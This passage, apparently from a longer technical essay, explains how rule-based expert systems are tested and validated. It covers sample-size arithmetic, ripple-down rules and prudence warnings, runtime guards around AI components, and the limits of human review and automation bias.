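A panel of experts reduces these problems but cannot eliminate them. In *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000) assumed that a panel's experts together knew everything relevant, but conceded that people cannot close the gap between what experts know and what is true in their field. For example, a panel that judged MYCIN before researchers understood Legionnaires' disease might have approved a treatment that left the infection untouched. The experts would have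 needed evidence beyond their own votes, such as the patient's later condition, to discover the mistake.

### What the comparative experiments found

Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang (1997), in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, describe the University of Minnesota experiment by Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai. The experiment covered several ways of choosing test cases, as well as the simple checker mentioned earlier. The expert system, MAPS, diagnosed problems in making computer chips. Its rules came from a specialist with 12 years' experience in the work, and it outperformed a colleague with seven.

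The researchers planted one fault at a time in the description of the problem, the description of the solution, the high-level design or the program code. They counted a fault as found if a method produced a failure that revealed it. Methods that did not use the program's internal structure found more of the faults from the early stages than of those planted in the code.

One possible reason is that a single early mistake can cause several faults in the finished program, which gives the tests more chances to reveal it. A missing concept is also an early mistake, so tests may have several chances to reveal that too. But the researchers knew the correct version of whatever they had altered, while developers who have never thought of a concept have no correct version to compare with the system's answers.

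Tsai and colleagues also ranked the methods by the effort needed to produce test cases. Random cases took less effort than cases chosen to represent each group of inputs or outputs, and deriving cases from the causes and effects in the specification took the most. Random testing is a good choice if faults are spread evenly across the possible inputs, but choosing cases from each group works better if faults are concentrated in a few places, as gaps in rare situations probably are.

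Miller's team at SAIC examined 134 techniques for testing and checking conventional software to see which could be used on expert systems. The team's experiment with systems from the nuclear industry supports using a checking tool, but not any particular way of choosing test cases.

Developers found it difficult to choose test cases. Tsai and colleagues summarise surveys from 1991 in which 63 percent of respondents named determining test coverage as a problem, and 60 percent named validating the knowledge. Of the systems surveyed, 52 percent had no documented requirements, so many testers had none from which to derive cases. Respondents reported that 75 percent of the systems were less accurate than expected. These figures may not apply to current rule engines.

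### How many cases are enough

A system that fails in a fraction *p* of cases has a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n* of handling *n* independent cases without failing. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough failure-free cases to bring this chance down to 5 percent, which is about 3/*p* cases. The last column of the table assumes that an expert needs five minutes to judge each case.

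| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free cases needed | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

A tester needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to show that fewer than one case in 1,000 fails. If one case fails, the tester needs a total of about 4,740 cases with no second failure to support the same claim. If the developers change the rules after the failure, the earlier results describe a different system, and the safest course is to start again with new cases.

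A less demanding claim needs fewer cases. The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995) gives the example of a system that was right in 93 percent of cases in a small preliminary trial. If that figure is accurate, a tester would need about 278 cases to show with 95 percent confidence that the system is right at least 90 percent of the time.

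Failure-free tests are better evidence of the overall failure rate than of individual gaps. The system in the earlier example has 200 gaps, each affecting one case in 100,000. It would fail about six times in 3,000 random cases. The tester would correctly conclude that it had not met the target of one failure in 1,000, but about 194 gaps would remain undiscovered. Cases aimed at suspected weaknesses might find more of them, but they do not count towards the 3,000 because they do not represent normal use.

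The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure and that the test cases resemble future use. A larger sample cannot guarantee either. If nobody examines the seals, 3,000 answers of "continue" may look correct even though some of the pumps are leaking. To make the test cases representative, the handbook recommends that anything likely to affect the system's reliability should vary in the sample much as it will in use. Testers can do this by setting aside real cases at the start of the project or collecting them where the system will run. But if the plant later starts drawing gritty water from a river, 3,000 correct results from its years with clean water will not show how often the monitor will fail.

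## Systems that recognise the limits of their knowledge

Developers can have a system check each new case for signs that it lies outside the system's knowledge, instead of looking for every gap beforehand. If the system finds any, it warns someone, who can work out the right answer and add the missing knowledge. MYCIN could give such a warning only when a doctor typed a name it did not have. Researchers call this ability prudence, and much of their work on it has used ripple-down rules, the method behind the thyroid system PEIRS.

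### Correcting one case at a time

According to Richards, developers traditionally gave little thought to maintenance because they expected a thorough analysis at the start to produce a complete model. With ripple-down rules, the expert instead expects errors, checks the system's answers while it is in use, and adds a rule only when an answer is wrong. The program stores the case, known as a cornerstone case, that prompted the rule.

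An engineer could build the pump monitor this way, starting with a single default rule that always advises "continue":

1. The first wrong answer concerns a hot pump with low flow and an open valve. The engineer says that it should shut down "because it's hot". The program adds the exception "if the pump is hot, then shut down" and stores the case.
2. The next hot pump has normal flow, and the monitor wrongly advises shutting down. The program displays the stored case beside the new one and asks for a difference. Only the flow differs, so the engineer adds "if the flow is normal, then look for the source of the heat". This is an exception to the shutdown rule, so the engine tries it only on hot pumps.
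3. A cool pump then turns up with low flow and an open valve, and the default rule advises "continue". The engineer wants to investigate the flow. "The flow is low" is not enough as a condition, because it is also true of the first stored case. The engineer therefore adds a second condition, that the pump is cool.

The system starts each new case at the default rule, works down through the exceptions that apply, and gives the advice of the last one. After three corrections, the monitor is right in seven of the eight combinations. It still shuts down a hot pump with low flow and a closed valve, whereas an engineer would open the valve. This error will remain until such a case occurs and someone corrects it.

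This method suits the way experts explain themselves. Compton and Jansen argued that an expert's reason is often good only in the context where the expert gives it. With this method, the engineer only has to say how one case differs from another, and the program applies that reason only in the context where it was given.

The stored cases protect earlier corrections, but not every correct answer. The program didn't store cases that the system handled correctly from the start, because they prompted no rule. A later rule can change the answer to such a case without anyone noticing.

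A patient may have two illnesses at once, so a medical system may need to reach more than one conclusion. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* describes a version of ripple-down rules that follows every branch whose conditions hold, so it can give several conclusions for one case.

Both versions need someone to check every answer. This takes a lot of time late in a system's development, when very few answers are wrong. Prudence analysis is meant to flag the answers that the expert should check.

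### Warnings from unfamiliar values

*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (Compton, Preston and colleagues, 1996) tested a simple form of warning. For each sequence of rules, the program records the values in cases that followed it. If a new case follows the same sequence but has a value outside the earlier range, the program warns the expert.

For example, suppose a monitor reads each pump's temperature, and every pump it has told to continue was between 35 and 62 degrees. A pump at 66 degrees gets the same advice, but with a warning. If the engineer approves the advice, the range extends to 66 and the next pump at that temperature gets no warning.

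The group tried this on three data sets, with a simulated expert in place of a person. The results were best on the Garvan thyroid data, where the system gave a wrong answer in 2.6 percent of cases. It issued warnings in 17 percent of all cases, and these caught about 92 percent of the errors. The table shows these rates applied to 10,000 cases.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
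| Warning | 239 | 1,461 | 1,700 |
| No warning | 21 | 8,279 | 8,300 |
| Total | 260 | 9,740 | 10,000 |

An expert who spent two minutes on each case would need about 57 hours to review the 1,700 warnings, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. Reviewing 1,700 randomly chosen cases would find only about 44 errors, so the warnings are far better than chance. But six out of seven warnings are false alarms, and 21 wrong answers get no warning.

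A larger share of warnings are false alarms as the system improves. Suppose the expert repairs the rules until only 26 answers in 10,000 are wrong, while the warnings remain as sensitive as before. About 24 of the 26 errors would trigger a warning, along with about 1,500 correct answers. The expert would have to read more than 60 warnings for each mistake found, and might well stop reading them carefully.

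The method also checks each finding separately, so it can miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar values. For example, the monitor may have let one pump with low flow and a closed valve continue, and another with normal flow and an open valve. It would then give no warning about a pump with low flow and an open valve, because it has handled each value before, although never the two together.

### Learning which answers to doubt

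Richard Dazeley and Byeong-Ho Kang's program looks at which rules fire together and ignores the values in the case (*Detecting the Knowledge Frontier*, in *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*, edited by Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues). If the combination of rules is unusual, the program treats the answer as doubtful. It doesn't need to keep every past case for comparison, which saves memory and computing time.

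The program uses a small neural network, which learns by adjusting the weights of the connections between its units. In one version, each rule has its own input, which is on if that rule produced one of the conclusions. Each unit in a second layer represents one pattern of inputs and responds with strength *e*^(−*r*²), where *r* measures how far the present pattern is from the unit's own. The response is 1 for an identical pattern and about 0.37 for a pattern that differs in one rule. The network multiplies each response by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum *s* into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)).

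When the expert corrects an answer, the program adds an input for the new rule and a unit for the new pattern. It then calculates the new unit's weight in one step. For example, if the sum for this pattern is −1, the confidence is about 0.27. A confidence of 0.9 requires a sum of about 2.2, so the new unit gets a weight of 3.2. The network will have high confidence the next time the same pattern appears.

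In a preliminary test, the program warned of 97.73 percent of the errors, and its false warning rate fell to 6.8 percent after 5,000 cases. If 260 of 10,000 answers were wrong, as in the Garvan example, these rates would give about 254 correct warnings and somewhat under 700 false ones. More than a quarter of the warnings would be correct, instead of one in seven.

Dazeley and Kang cautioned that nobody could yet compare the two methods directly. They had used random data and a simulated expert whose judgements were always consistent, in a field that did not change. The simulated expert also checked every case, with or without a warning, so the network could learn from the errors it had missed. A real expert who checked only the cases with warnings would never correct those errors. If the program treated uncorrected answers as correct, it could become more confident in its mistakes.

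Later work supports the approach, though it doesn't remove all of these doubts. Dazeley and Kang (2008) reported in *Detecting the knowledge boundary with prudence analysis* that a method based on the structure of the knowledge compared well with earlier ones. Dazeley, Park and Kang (2011) extended prudence analysis beyond medical data in *Online knowledge validation with prudence analysis in a document management application*. In *Evaluating accuracy in prudence analysis for cyber security*, Maruatona, Vamplew and colleagues combined warnings based on values with warnings based on structure.

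Tracking values and tracking rules are worth combining because they detect different gaps. In the original pump monitor, Rule 3 gives the advice "continue" for every cool pump. The first time a cool pump has low flow, a program that tracks values can warn the engineer. A program that tracks only rules can't, because Rule 3 also fires alone for healthy cool pumps. A medical system, however, may often have fired a rule about pregnancy and a rule about the prostate, but never both for the same patient. If both fire together, a program that tracks rules can detect the new combination, even if all the values are familiar.

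Neither method can detect the leaking seal if the temperature, flow and valve position are all normal. Making the warnings more sensitive doesn't help, because any setting that flagged the leaking pump would also flag every healthy pump with the same readings.

However, the findings can sometimes show signs that a concept is missing. The hospital alert for smokers failed because nobody had thought of varenicline as a treatment for dry eyes. If the program had recorded how each patient took the drug, the first nasal spray would have triggered a warning about an unfamiliar value, and an expert who investigated it might have discovered the new use.

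### What the system must never do

A developer can also prevent some harmful answers without knowing whether a case is unfamiliar. In 1988, Rushby proposed that developers separate three kinds of requirement. Service requirements cover input formats, speed, explanations and similar features, which developers can specify as precisely as they would for any other software. Desired competency is how well the system should perform, usually compared with human experts. Minimum competency is the worst performance allowed, and often consists of things the system must never do.

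His example was AALPS, a system that planned how to load army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft. The best loading plan is hard to define, and it is even harder to prove that a given plan is the best. But if the crew will drop equipment by parachute, the aircraft has to stay balanced throughout the unloading, and a separate program can check this by calculating the centre of gravity at every stage.

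Two four-tonne vehicles balance each other if one is three metres in front of the aircraft's balance point and the other is three metres behind it. Once the crew drops the rear one, the remaining vehicle pulls the nose down with a moment of 12 tonne-metres. Whether that is safe depends on the aircraft, but every stage needs to be checked because a check at take-off alone would miss it.

The checking program needs no information about how AALPS chose the plan, so it can reject an unbalanced plan whatever gap in the rules produced it. A similar check could stop the pump monitor from advising "continue" while the flow is low, even when its rules produce that advice.

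A system can meet the minimum requirements without being useful. For example, an AALPS that left every vehicle on the ground would never unbalance an aircraft. Someone also has to think of each requirement, and the program has to be able to measure whatever that requirement refers to.

Developers still need a way to assess desired competency. Where experts make judgements from a few measurements, Rushby suggested comparing the system with a linear model, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results. Such models can predict better than experts. In a study of students' grades at the University of Oregon, expert judges' predictions had an average validity of 0.37, compared with 0.60 for a model that gave every measurement equal weight and 0.69 for the best linear model.

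Rushby thought that a complex expert system should at least do better than a linear model. He also proposed using the model to decide which test cases an expert should examine. When the model and the system agree, the tester can accept the answer or check only a sample of such cases, and when they disagree, the case goes to the expert. This saves expert time, but agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right when both leave out the same thing.

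### Guards that do not share the system's blind spots

Rushby returned to these problems with Robin Bloomfield in the report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), which covers both rule-based and learned systems. They write that expert systems declined partly because rules that were individually reasonable could be inconsistent or incomplete together. Modern systems that reason with explicit statements use better technology, but Bloomfield and Rushby think the difficulty of assuring them is largely the same.

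Machine learning has a similar problem for a different reason. Developers train a system on examples and hope it will also be right on similar ones, but no strong method guarantees this. People can at least read the premises of a rule-based system, while a neural network may contain billions of numbers that nobody can interpret in enough detail. Bloomfield and Rushby say that combining the two approaches does not solve the problem.

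They therefore recommend trusting these components as little as possible and surrounding them with guards. A guard is a simpler program that monitors the system while it runs and intervenes if the system's behaviour breaks a safety requirement. Guards resemble the separate check on AALPS, except that a guard may have to act within a fraction of a second.

The guard's simplicity matters because testing alone cannot justify very high confidence. If a system has run for *n* hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n*. If engineers have examined the design closely enough to be 95 percent confident that it contains no faults, the same *n* hours can support a prediction of about 10*n* more hours without a failure. Engineers can examine a small guard this closely, but not a large neural network.

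A guard also needs reliable information. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain region. An ordinary navigation system can work out the aircraft's position, and an ordinary guidance system can take over if it strays, so the guard does not depend on AI. A self-driving car is harder to guard. If the guard uses the same picture of the road as the car, and a pedestrian is missing from that picture, the guard will approve a dangerous manoeuvre.

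The pump has the same problem if its guard uses only the same three findings as the monitor. A separate leak detector that stops the pump would protect against the leaking seal even though the monitor's rules still did not cover leaks. Someone has to think of leaks before installing the detector, but the rules can stay the same.

Using two different systems is another way to reduce shared mistakes. If each fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail on the same case only once in 100 million. But some cases are hard for every system, so the failures may not be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against relying on the 100 million figure because nobody can feasibly prove independence.

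In one of their examples, the vision system of a car on a motorway mistakes a picture of a bicycle on the back of a truck for a real bicycle. A second system, which contains the rule that bicycles are not allowed on motorways, could override the report. But that rule is too general, because if a cyclist were riding on the motorway illegally, the second system might discard a correct warning.

Guards can make a system unusable if they intervene too often, as with a car that brakes for every shadow. Nuclear power plants deal with this by using three systems. One runs the plant efficiently, a second keeps it within safe limits while it continues to operate, and a third shuts it down if it exceeds those limits anyway. Engineers can get the strongest assurance that the third system works because its task is simple, and the other two make expensive shutdowns rare.

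Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend specifying the conditions in which a system may operate, such as motorways but not city streets. The system must then detect reliably when it has left those conditions. Prudence analysis, by contrast, infers the limits from past cases. Before anyone had seen the damage that grit does, an engineer could declare the pump monitor valid only for clean water. But the monitor could enforce this limit only if something measured the grit.

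Minor violations can give an earlier warning. If a car is meant to stay a metre away from pedestrians but often comes closer, it may have a dirty sensor, or a design fault if many cars do the same. The Boston hospital's graphs of its alerts could help in a similar way, because a sudden fall in alerts would give staff a reason to look for a fault.

### People as a safeguard

Warnings and guards often end with a request for human help, because people can use knowledge that nobody put into the program. A mechanic may smell burning or see water on the floor, neither of which is among the pump's findings. On the second shuttle mission, automatic systems handled the routine monitoring while engineers worked out that the idle fuel cell could explode.

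R1 also benefited from human review. Rushby reports that about a year after Digital accepted the system for routine use, an expert was still checking its configurations and changing 40 to 50 percent of them. Reviewers sometimes disagreed with one another, so some changes may not have been improvements, but without review many mistakes could have reached the factory.

Davis accepted that this division of labour, in which machines handle routine cases and people handle exceptions, could work well. But he objected that it fails in very complex plants, where alarms can overwhelm people, as they did at Three Mile Island. He therefore wanted programs that could diagnose unexpected events themselves.

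His objection also applies to prudence analysis. A laboratory that can review reports the next morning may be able to handle warnings in 17 percent of cases. At the same rate, a system that made a decision about each of 1,000 pumps every minute would produce 170 warnings a minute.

Too few interruptions can instead lead users to trust the system too much. Rushby mentioned folklore that users either rely on a decision aid completely or ignore it. Bloomfield and Rushby call excessive trust automation bias, and doubt that people are always good judges of a machine whose picture of the world differs from their own. If only 21 of 8,300 cases without a warning are wrong, an expert has little reason to keep checking them carefully.

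People can also misread a situation when the instruments are right. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 at Kegworth in 1989. A fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke entered the cabin. On the earlier 737s that the pilots knew, the cabin's air came from the right engine, so they shut that one down. Several instruments showed that the problem was in the left engine, which later failed, and 47 people died. A useful assistant would have had to recognise the pilots' mistaken belief and point them to the evidence against it.

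Some designs give users more help in judging the advice. *Embedding expert systems in semi-formal domains* (Whitley, 1990) describes a tool, developed in the late 1980s, that let users ask why a system had not reached a conclusion and see what would happen if they changed an answer. Whitley wanted users to explore the boundaries of the knowledge base using their own experience. A user of the pump monitor could discover in this way that it never asks about the seal, so nothing about the seal affects its advice. This exploration takes time, so it would have helped little in an emergency like Three Mile Island.

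NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, guidance for machine learning and related systems, recommends that a system with low confidence offer several possible answers, refer the case to a person or decline to answer. It also tells projects to measure whether human oversight works, for instance by recording how often people override the system and how long they spend on the task.

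A low override rate is hard to interpret, because the system may be right or the reviewers may be approving everything. A project team could find out by mixing known errors into the cases reviewers see. Suppose reviewers notice 60 percent of these planted errors. If they did equally well on the Garvan warnings, they would correct about 143 of the 239 errors that triggered a warning. Including the 21 errors that triggered no warning, about 117 of the original 260 would remain, even though the warnings had flagged 92 percent.
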